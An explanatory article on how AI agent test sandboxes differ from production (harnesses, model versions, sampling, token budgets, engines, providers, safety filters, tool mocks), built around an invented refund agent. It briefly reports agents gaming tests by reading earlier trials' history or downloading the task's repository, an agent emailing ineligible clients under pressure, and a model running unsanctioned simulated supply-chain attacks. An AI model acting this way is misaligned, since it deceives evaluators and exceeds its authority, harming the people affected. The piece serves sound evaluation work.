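# Environment Fidelity in AI Agent Testing: How Test Sandboxes Differ from Production and How to Record It

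## Test environments, production and what fidelity means

An AI agent combines a language model, which works through a task in steps by calling tools, with software that runs the model in a loop. A coding agent reads files and runs tests, and a customer-service agent looks up orders and pays refunds. Companies usually try an agent in a protected test environment before giving it real work, and they use the results to decide whether it is ready. The test environment always differs somewhat from production, the setting where the agent will do that work. It may have a different version of the model, simpler tools, tighter permissions or a less demanding stream of tasks. Environment fidelity is how closely a test environment matches production in the respects that affect the behaviour being tested.

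The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, passes on its tool calls, manages its context (the text in front of the model at a given step) and decides when it stops. Many researchers call it the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns test tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome. A sandbox is a test environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems and people. A staging environment is a running copy of the production system, without real customers, where engineers rehearse a release. Production is the environment where the agent does real work with real consequences.

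### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent that reads customers' tickets, checks their orders and issues refunds. It tests the agent on 400 tickets and finds 4 wrong refunds.

| Invented refund agent | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version | A model name that the provider can repoint to another version |
| Payment service | A mock that never fails | A live service; 2% of calls time out, with three calls per ticket |
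| Refund limit | $50 | $500 |
| Memory | Emptied after each ticket | Customer notes kept for 90 days |
| Arrival of work | 400 tickets, one at a time | 3,000 tickets a day, shared by six parallel workers |

A mock stands in for a real tool and returns prepared or generated answers. The refund limit is part of the agent's authority, which is what it is able and allowed to do: its credentials, permissions, spending limits and required approvals. Memory is information that the harness keeps from earlier steps or tasks and shows to the model later. The work queue is the stream of tasks waiting for the agent, including their order, volume, mix and repeats.

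Four errors in 400 tickets is a rate of 1%. At that rate, the agent would issue about 30 wrong refunds a day in production. Each row of the table is a reason to doubt this estimate, and it is often unclear whether the true number would be higher or lower. For example, ninety days of customer notes might help the agent spot a repeated claim, or they might mislead it.

### The deployment is what gets tested

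A test runs a deployment, which is a particular combination of model, harness, tools, credentials and operating environment at a stated time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on assurance for banks and similar firms, uses the deployment as its unit of analysis and also includes the accountable owner. It calls an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials "a different risk object" from the same product with production credentials. On that view, the invented retailer has two deployments and has tested only one of them.

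There is good evidence that the parts around the model can change results, though the size of the effect varies a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-repair tasks in *SWE-bench Pro* with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard of the older SWE-bench. Among models entered with at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst score is 15.6 percentage points. These figures are observational, and different teams put different amounts of effort into their entries. Even repeat entries with the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points.

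*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives a similar picture from a controlled comparison of five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. The widest gap between harnesses for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The baseline harness also had somewhat different tools, so the control loop may not account for the whole difference.

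By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the coding benchmark, found that changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Scores on the repaired benchmark range from 87.2% to 99.4%, which leaves little room for a harness to help or hurt. A tester therefore cannot assume how much the harness matters without trying it on the tasks in question.

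An agent's written instructions are also part of its deployment. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a simulated Hong Kong asset manager and asked an agent to email quarterly updates to clients, while a "manager" sent six messages pressing for more recipients. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it helped with client communications. The model, records and pressure were the same. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the more specific instructions, but the results section reports that figure for a milder version with three messages.) The study is a single-author preprint with few runs per condition, but a difference of 9 runs in 15 is hard to attribute to chance. Voroshilov concludes that "assurance obtained at the model level does not transfer to the deployment."

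Testers can still compare models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a tester must first declare the candidate, the thing being compared. If the candidate is the model, the harness and environment should stay fixed while the models change. If it is the complete agent system, the harness is part of what the score measures. A company about to deploy an agent needs to know how its whole deployment will perform, and a ranking of models covers only part of that.

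### Why testers do not simply use production

Testing in production would give perfect fidelity, but the main objection is that mistakes there can do harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent in training cannot safely learn by trial and error on production databases, live websites and financial services, and that a sandbox allows it to fail without irreversible damage. The same reasoning applies to tests. If the invented refund agent makes a mistake in production, the retailer loses real money.

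Copying production into a separate system removes that danger, but real tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, which could then leak from the copy as well. Copies are also expensive. In *Fidelity and Validity*, which is about military simulation, Hughes and Rolek (2003) point to live training exercises that cost several million dollars each and put people at risk. They expect extra spending on a simulation to increase fidelity a lot at first and less later.

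Tests also need to be repeatable. To compare two versions of an agent, a tester has to give both the same tasks under the same conditions, and conditions in production keep changing. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment. Its engineers had seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history left by earlier trials. In the same guide, Anthropic also recommends that the agent under test work roughly as it does in production. These two recommendations conflict when an agent has memory. The invented retailer empties the agent's memory after each ticket, which makes the trials independent, but it will never run the agent that way for customers.

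Once an agent is in production, companies learn about real use and real failures by monitoring it. According to Anthropic, the drawback of monitoring is that problems reach users before the company knows about them.

### Three environments and two gaps

Comparing a test with production involves three things: the test environment as described, the test environment as it actually was, and production, where the agent will work. The description may differ from the environment that was actually used, which creates a description gap. The production gap is the difference between the environment actually used in the test and production.

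Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives an example of a description gap. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recommends an amount of processor time and memory for each task. Anthropic's system treated those amounts as hard limits and killed a task's container, the sealed package in which it runs, as soon as it exceeded them. The sandbox provider behind the official leaderboard allowed brief overruns. The same specification therefore produced two different environments, and a reader could not tell from the specification alone which one had produced a given score. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement and 0.5% with no cap. With the model, harness and tasks unchanged, the success rate was 6 points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting.

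A tester can find a description gap by inspecting the running test system and its logs, without knowing anything about production. Finding a production gap requires knowing how production is set up and how it behaves, and part of that gap will be deliberate, like the invented retailer's mock payment service. A change that widens one gap can also narrow the other. If a leftover cache had let customer notes survive from one test ticket to the next, the retailer's description of its test would have been false, but the test would have been slightly closer to production. A description gap is more dangerous when a misconfigured sandbox lets the agent reach things that the description rules out.

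### Defining fidelity

The idea of fidelity is much older than AI agents. Hughes and Rolek take their definition from a 1999 study group on military simulation, led by Gross. The group defined fidelity as the degree to which a simulation measurably or perceptibly matches the state and behavior of something real, or of another standard its makers have chosen. The thing to be reproduced is called the referent. The group added that people who state a level of fidelity should say which measures or standards they used. For an agent test, the referent is the production environment, including its error rates and its queue of work.

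Hughes and Rolek then separate fidelity from validity. Fidelity is the match with the referent, which they hold can be measured. Validity is a judgement on whether a simulation suits a specific application, and someone must make it again for each application. US defence policy also ties validation to purpose, defining it as accuracy from the perspective of the model's intended uses, as cited by STAT COE, a US defence centre for test methods. Environment fidelity, as defined here, combines both ideas, because it concerns a match with a referent only in the respects that bear on the behaviour being judged. Someone must choose those respects before any numerical measure of the match can mean much.

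AI researchers use "fidelity" in more than one way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses it for whether an artificial environment works in a way that resembles the target setting. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks five types of environment by fidelity, from recorded logs at the lowest level to live systems at the highest, and reports that benchmarks at higher levels find more unsafe behaviour than lower ones that cover similar risks. This suggests that low-fidelity tests can miss unsafe behaviour. But the ranking doesn't show how well a particular test matches a particular deployment, because a test on a live website ranks highest even if the agent will be deployed on a different one.

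Hsu and colleagues focus on the particular deployment. They want each test result to come with an environment-fidelity statement, the part of a test report where testers describe how the test setting matched production and where they know it differed.

### Neighbouring ideas

Isolation is the extent to which an environment keeps the agent's actions inside it. It protects people and systems outside, but it often lowers fidelity because the easiest way to contain an agent is to remove tools or access it would otherwise have. Dan and colleagues cut off all network access except the connection to the model, with good reason. When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the repository that the task came from in 25 of 642 runs. But the agents programmers use at work can often read the web, so a score earned without web access measures performance on a somewhat different job.

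Reproducibility is the ability to run a test again and get the same result, apart from variation in the agent itself. A mock that never fails is highly reproducible. So is a fixed collection of documents used in place of live web search, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for comparing models. They liken such tests to a wind tunnel, where controlled airflow lets engineers compare two wings but the results don't guarantee performance in untested conditions. Hsu and colleagues describe the same trade-off between fidelity and comparability for institutions. Tests in a bank's own environment are faithful to that bank but hard to compare with another bank's. A shared reference environment allows comparison, but it is uncertain how far the results transfer.

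How realistic an environment looks to a person is a poor guide to its fidelity. A payment page can look perfect in a screenshot and return the wrong error codes, and an agent that works through text may never see the page. According to the survey of agentic environments, the fidelity of symbolic environments, which consist of rules, lies in realistic task logic and real user needs, not in appearance. A model may also detect small giveaways that a person would overlook. For example, all the email addresses in Voroshilov's simulation end in ".invalid", which is a sensible precaution against sending real mail but also a hint that the environment is simulated. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested.

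*Dev/prod parity*, a long-standing rule in software engineering, advises developers to "keep development, staging, and production as similar as possible." It is part of The Twelve-Factor App, a set of principles for web applications that came out of the hosting company Heroku. The rule aims to reduce the delay between writing and releasing code, the separation between the people who write it and those who deploy it, and differences in tools. For example, if a developer uses the small SQLite database in development and PostgreSQL in production, small incompatibilities can make code that passed its tests fail in production. The rule therefore calls for using the same type and version of each service, such as the database, in every environment. Heroku's *Development and Configuration Principles* repeats the warning.

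That rule would help the invented retailer, but it was written for ordinary software. The retailer could run identical code on identical databases and still test with a $50 limit and an empty memory. Parity also requires removing every difference, while fidelity allows differences that don't affect the question being tested. This matters when removing a difference would mean sending real money to customers.

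External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the study that produced it. It is a property of the finding, whereas fidelity is a property of the environment. A faithful environment makes external validity more likely but does not guarantee it. Even in a good sandbox, 400 tickets from one quiet week may be too few or too alike for the finding to hold elsewhere. Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is closer to fidelity because it concerns how well a study's tasks and setting resemble the ordinary circumstances that the finding is about. Environment fidelity is narrower, since it concerns resemblance to one deployment at one time. Hsu and colleagues accordingly ask institutions for a bounded claim, which names the conditions under which it holds and the changes that would invalidate it.

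### Faithful for which question?

Fidelity depends on the behaviour being judged, so a sandbox that is good for one purpose can be worthless for another. Hughes and Rolek accept a crude model of part of a system if that part has little influence on what the analyst wants to know. For the crew of an anti-aircraft missile battery, they rate each human ability by how much it matters at each stage of an engagement. Tracking skill rates high because, although the radar normally follows its target automatically, enemy jamming often forces the crew to do it by hand. Anyone relying on a simulation that left this out would misjudge the whole system. GTRI's *Evaluating fidelity of a simulation* likewise argues that nobody can rate a simulation's fidelity without looking at its context.

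Whether the mock payment service in the invented refund case is faithful enough depends on what the retailer wants to test. It is faithful enough for testing whether the agent is polite and explains its decisions clearly after a refund goes through. The agent sees a confirmation and writes to the customer, and neither step depends on whether money moved.

Suppose the retailer wants to know what the agent does when a payment fails. With three payment calls per ticket and 3,000 tickets a day, the agent makes about 9,000 payment calls a day in production, and about 180 of them time out. After a timeout, it may be unclear whether the customer has the money. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may leave the customer unpaid. None of the 400 test tickets includes a timeout, so the 4 wrong refunds are no evidence either way about how the agent handles one. More test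 tickets or a more lifelike payment screen would not help. The retailer would need a mock that sometimes times out, including after the payment has gone through.

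## Which model was tested

The invented retailer's test used a dated model version, while its production system uses a name that can be repointed to another version. A better payment mock would not fix this mismatch. Even if test and production used the same name, they might not have run the same model.

When a request names a model, the provider's router sends it to a group of servers. There an inference engine, the software that runs the model, uses the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Sampling settings control how the engine picks a token from those probabilities. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and settings for reasoning effort and token budget limit how long it works. Safety filters may block the request or the answer. Because any of these can change while the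 name stays the same, *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to verify hosted models, treats model names as claims that a buyer has to check.

### Checkpoints and version names

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Evaluators sometimes test a different checkpoint from the one customers later receive. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, to test a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 the following April. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same set of puzzles.

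OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It had less computation available when answering, could take images as input, and had extra tuning for chat and products. The preview's training had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the lower scores. The comparison also lacks a valid score for the released model at high effort, because it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at that setting, which ARC Prize considered too few for its leaderboard. Answers that came back earlier were also more often right, so accuracy on those 37 would probably overstate the model's ability.

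A newer checkpoint can also do better than the one tested. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes cyberattack simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did better. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos" could not tell which result applied.

Version pinning means requesting a model by its dated version instead of its general name. It would stop the invented retailer's provider from moving the agent to new weights without warning and let the retailer choose when to test an update. But a pin usually covers only the weights. The provider can still change the servers, engine or filters, and the retailer can still change its own prompt and settings.

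### Prompts, sampling and reasoning effort

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, including a fault in context management. The API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. Someone who tested the model through the API before and after March 4, with effort set explicitly, would have seen no change, even though Claude Code users on the default setting were getting less reasoning.

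On April 16, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter messages. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the line included, and Anthropic withdrew it. Some staff had also been using a different build from the public one, and Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public build.

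Sampling settings are easier to overlook. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that greedy tests check only the most likely output, although many users sample from the whole range. If the invented retailer tested at zero and ran production at a higher temperature, an unlikely but expensive mistake, such as refunding the wrong order, might appear only in production.

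### Token budgets

A token budget caps how much text an agent can read and write during a task. It matters most on long tasks, where the cap can end an attempt that was going well. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on private cyber tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

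A separate study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in cyber evaluations up to 50 million tokens. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and concludes that most evaluations understate what an agent could do in a deployment without such limits.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond cyber tasks. AISI notes that results from METR, a research institute that measures what AI agents can do, suggest the gains may not continue for all software work. But AISI later found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks.

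Longer tasks also need much larger token budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* covers an analysis of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. In a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A failure at 2 million tokens would therefore be weak evidence of a model's skill level at that task.

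A low token cap can still make sense. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. Without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and a shared cap lets it compare models. AISI acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do. For a company, the relevant budget is the one its agent will have in production. A score earned with 50 million tokens may be too optimistic for an agent limited to one million.

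### Inference engines and numerical precision

Two engines can produce different text from the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and engines do the arithmetic in different orders or with different shortcuts. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after it may then change. Zhu and colleagues note that in an agent, one early difference can lead to a different tool call and a different result for the model to work from.

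Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect with five open-weight models, four benchmarks and five popular engines, plus a reference engine. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and hardware the same, used greedy decoding, and averaged each configuration over twelve random seeds. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for a small reasoning model that scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama. The other engines were within 5 points of one another, so Ollama accounts for most of that gap. Another model's scores on the same problems varied by 0.4 points across all the engines.

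The study attributes the differences partly to default settings in particular engines, which a tester can correct, and partly to numerical drift from techniques that make engines faster. Engines with similar scores can also give different answers. The small reasoning model gave a different answer with Ollama than with the reference engine on 27% of the mathematics problems, a larger difference than the gap in accuracy. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get around safety training also varied by 8.9 points between engines. All the models were fairly small (4 billion to 30 billion parameters), so the study doesn't establish how large the effect is for leading commercial models.

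Even a change inside one engine can alter a model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the code for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, changed the output on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of those changes may be harmless differences in wording, but the engine can still affect a score, and test reports commonly omit it. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Pape and colleagues also surveyed machine-learning papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines, and found that only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the engine.

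### The same model from different providers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same ones. A host may quantize the weights (store them with fewer bits) to save money. It may also set the model up incorrectly.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which a customer sends requests) for four of Meta's Llama models. They collected answers to the same prompts from each endpoint and from the published weights, then tested whether answers from the same source resembled one another more than they resembled answers from the other source. If an endpoint is faithful to the published weights, there should be no such difference beyond chance. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's answers would have.

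That audit is two years old, but more recent measurements show the problem persists. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent requests for six open models to competing providers. On short mathematics probes, accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 providers, but all nine providers they compared on a simple classification task scored 100%. In larger tests, one provider's copy of the model was close to normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning, so a quick check with easy questions would have missed the fault.

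Neither price nor advertised quantization level reliably indicated quality. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. In some cases the cheapest acceptable provider had changed, mostly because providers had become available, limited their traffic or left the market. A company that tests with one provider and switches to a cheaper one for production has changed its deployment, even if both list the same model.

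### Serving faults that evaluations missed

A company that serves its own model can also get this wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, while the model names stayed the same.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% on Google's. Routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

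The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround for a mismatch in numerical precision had hidden this problem until engineers removed the workaround. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A tester who sends tasks one at a time to a quiet server might never trigger such a fault.

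Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases, but its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This is the company's own account, though it has little reason to exaggerate its failure. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", because a test on separate servers cannot reveal a fault in how production routes its traffic.

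Customers can monitor for changes too. Gao and colleagues' method can compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, so it also works for closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper check that requests a single token and compares the returned probabilities with earlier ones. This check can detect a single step of further training.

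Many endpoints do not return probabilities. For those, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a slight change to the model then shifts how often each appears. The invented retailer could run a check like this every day. An alarm would indicate that something had changed, but not whether the agent now made more wrong refunds.

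### Tests with the safety filters switched off

Some differences between the tested model and the released one are deliberate. Evaluators measuring the most a model can do may ask its developer to switch off the filters, because they can't learn whether the model is capable of a task if the request is blocked. In September 2026, AISI published results from a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters switched off. AISI found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026).

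This is evidence of how the model behaves without the filters, which matters if the filters miss something, someone gets around them, or OpenAI gives some customers a less restricted version. But 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product would do the same, because customers use it with filters on and for other tasks, and the released weights may differ from those AISI tested. The result also doesn't show that the filters would have prevented the attacks. Testing that would require running the same simulations with the filters on and comparing the two rates.

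Filters can also make an agent look less capable than its model is. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which may block requests under its content policy. Unless the tester logs these blocks separately, a benchmark may count them as failures by the model. A company testing its own agent, though, needs to include blocked requests in its results because they affect its customers. If a filter stopped the invented refund agent from reading a complaint about an injury from a broken glass, the customer would still be waiting for a refund. The retailer should therefore test with the same filters it will use in production.

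### Rerunning the refund test after an update

Suppose a new version of the invented refund agent's model comes out, and the retailer wants to know whether it makes more mistakes than the old one. The old version made 4 wrong refunds in 400 test tickets, or 1%. If the rate rose to 2%, the agent would make about 60 wrong refunds a day in production instead of 30, so the retailer would want to detect the increase.

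The number of tickets needed depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the retailer accepts. A common choice is a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual approximation:

tickets per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

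The number is large because errors are rare, so most tickets show no difference between the versions. Rerunning 400 tickets per version could catch a disastrous update, but the chance of detecting a doubling in errors is only about 21%. If the old version made 4 wrong refunds and the new one made 8, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time with two equally good versions. The new version would need to make 12 for the difference to be statistically significant.

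The retailer can reduce the number of tickets it needs by giving both versions the same ones and counting those that only one version gets wrong. In the best case, where the new version repeats all of the old one's mistakes and adds some of its own, about 800 tickets would be enough. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, it would still need about 2,300. This requires being able to run the old version, which is a practical reason to pin versions. If the provider has already pointed the name to the new version, the retailer may have only the results from its original 400 tickets to compare with.

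## Simulated, replayed and live tools

An agent knows about the invented retailer's orders and payments only through its tools. The retailer's mock payment service never fails, so the retailer cannot learn from testing how the agent handles failed payments, even if it serves exactly the same model in test and production.

### What happens in a tool call

A test can differ from production at each step of a tool call. The harness first shows the model a description of the tool, and the model bases its plan on what the description mentions. If a retailer's test description left out partial refunds, the agent would refund whole orders in the test, even though it could refund a single item in production.

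The argument format, or schema, determines which values the model may supply, and providers have different rules for schemas. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's strict mode requires developers to mark every field as required and let optional ones hold an empty value, while Google's Gemini supports only part of a common schema standard. A developer who moves a tool from one provider to another may have to narrow a field that used to accept anything, so the agent can do less with the tool even though its name is the same.

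Software then parses the model's output into a call it can execute. Some providers return the call as structured data. In other setups, the harness or the serving software extracts it from text, often with a parser written for one model. If the call is malformed, the harness may show the model an error, repair the call or ask for another attempt. If the test and production systems parse calls or handle errors differently, the same attempted refund could succeed in the test and fail in production.

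Next the tool runs against a mock, a copy or the real service and returns a response. Some harnesses keep results and errors in labelled fields, while others merge everything into a chat history. An agent can correct the amount if it sees "refund exceeds order total", but has to guess what went wrong if it sees only "request failed".

Finally, many software libraries automatically retry failed calls without reporting the failure to the model. A call that appears to have failed may have gone through, in which case retrying it repeats the action. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested a layer that silently retried failed calls up to three times. The share of tasks in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

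### One model in four harnesses

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the whole harness can affect performance on professional work. It tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. The tasks included screening résumés, writing investment reports and scheduling clinical-trial visits. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.2, however, scored higher in Copilot (54.91) than in Claude Code (39.47).

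The design supports a claim about whole products. Lu and colleagues fixed the version of each product and ran all of them in sealed containers, but left each product's default settings in place. Token limits and sampling may therefore have differed along with the tools and prompts, and readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, which could favour Claude over other models, though this matters less when all four products run Opus.

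Lu and colleagues also give little information about chance variation. They tested 14 of the 24 possible pairings of model and product and repeated only the best one. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, which they report as a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83. The usual calculation for three runs gives about ±4.5. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex is probably real if scores in Codex vary by a similar amount, but the 3-point gap between Claude Code and Copilot could easily be chance. The gap with Codex also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 24 points in finance and about 4 in human resources, procurement and technology research.

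### Five substitutes for a real tool

Most agent tests use one or more of five substitutes for unrestricted access to a real tool.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mock | The call format, and any delays or faults the tester scripts | Changing state, unless the tester programs it; unexpected delays, rate limits and malformed answers; real side effects |
| Recorded responses | Real answers, including errors and malformed answers from the recording | Answers to calls nobody recorded; changes caused by the agent; current delays and rate limits; side effects |
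| Seeded copy of a real service | Changing state, the service's own error handling, side effects inside the copy | Production traffic, with its delays, rate limits and partial failures; effects on outside companies |
| Vendor test account | The vendor's call format, checks and error codes; simulated side effects | Real money and customer history; production's delays, rate limits and rare faults |
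| Live read-only access | Current data, real delays, rate limits and malformed answers | Writes, including their partial failures and side effects; repeatability |

A fixed mock is easy to build and run, and it always returns the same response to the same call, but its responses may contradict each other. Suppose the invented retailer's mock confirms a refund without updating the order record. An agent that checks the order would see no refund and might issue another. The agent would score worse because of a check that would be sensible in production. A tester can program the mock to keep track of state, or have a language model generate its responses.

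Recorded responses contain oddities that a programmer might not think to put in a mock. But an agent can take a new route through a task, and if it looks up a customer's previous order when nobody recorded that lookup, the test has no response to return. Recordings also don't change in response to the agent's actions, so after a refund, the recorded order still shows the old balance.

A seeded copy runs the real software with data supplied by the tester. The security company Abnormal AI describes such a system in *Make Every PR Prove Itself*. Its coding agents propose more than 200 code changes a day, and an agent can test a change in an environment with its own databases, which run the same version of the same database software as the deployed service. Engineers copy some of the data from a deployed test system, but they generate artificial records for message streams because real messages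 would be risky to leave in a sandbox. The agents replace only the services they are changing and share the rest.

Abnormal AI reports that an environment of this kind starts in under five minutes, whereas its normal release process takes 20 to 30. That makes frequent testing practical, but fidelity is uneven within a single environment because the database engine is real while the messages passing through it are artificial. The company acknowledges that some behaviour appears only after engineers merge a change.

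Outside vendors often provide test accounts, where developers can make fake payments and trigger chosen errors. The invented retailer could use one to check whether the payment company would accept the agent's refund requests. It would learn less about how long real refunds take on a busy day, because test accounts don't carry the same traffic.

Live read-only access gives the agent the most realistic information but makes test runs less repeatable. Zhu and colleagues give the example of version 4 of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark that standardises the tools for searching the web and fetching pages, though the pages themselves can still change between runs. Read-only credentials also restrict what the agent is allowed to do. If the retailer combined live order records with a mock refund tool, the agent would again issue refunds that never appeared in the records.

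### Reproducing data that keeps changing

A tester can use different substitutes for different tools. In *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) describe a test system at the delivery company DoorDash for an agent that helps merchants. They sort tools by how the underlying data changes and reproduce each kind differently.

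For tools that read settled data, which no longer changes, the test sets the clock to the date the task was created. In one task, a merchant asks for daily revenue from April 13 to April 19, 2026, and the test sets the clock to April 28. The sales for that week are final, so a query should return the same figures whenever the test runs, and the answer must include the total of $352.28.

Other tools read current state, such as a menu price that may change tomorrow. Setting the clock back does not help if the service returns only today's price, so the test freezes the payload by saving the answer the tool gave when the task was created and returning it in every run.

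Tools that write data need a third method, which Vashisht and colleagues call seed-then-read-back. The test creates a known starting state, lets the agent act and then reads the resulting state. The grade depends on what the agent changed, regardless of what it told the merchant. If the test fails to create the starting state, the task scores zero.

The invented retailer could use all three methods. It could set the clock for tests involving last year's purchases, freeze the delivery status of a parcel in transit and seed an order before each refund. After the refund, it would check the amount and count the payments sent.

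A weakness of the scheme is that the test stages only the data the tester expects a task to need. Any call outside that scope reaches live state, and nothing flags it. The agent may then reason correctly from today's data and give an answer that doesn't match the stored one, which the test scores as an ordinary mistake. This could penalise thorough agents, since every extra lookup is another chance to leave the staged data. Logging every call outside the staged scope would at least let a tester separate these cases from real errors.

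Tasks also go out of date as prices and policies change. Vashisht and colleagues can generate new tasks from current data, though they have not yet measured how quickly results from an old set stop applying. An agent has to complete each new task with the available tools before a person reviews it. None of the three methods reproduces a slow or failing service, so a tester has to add faults separately.

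### Adding faults on purpose

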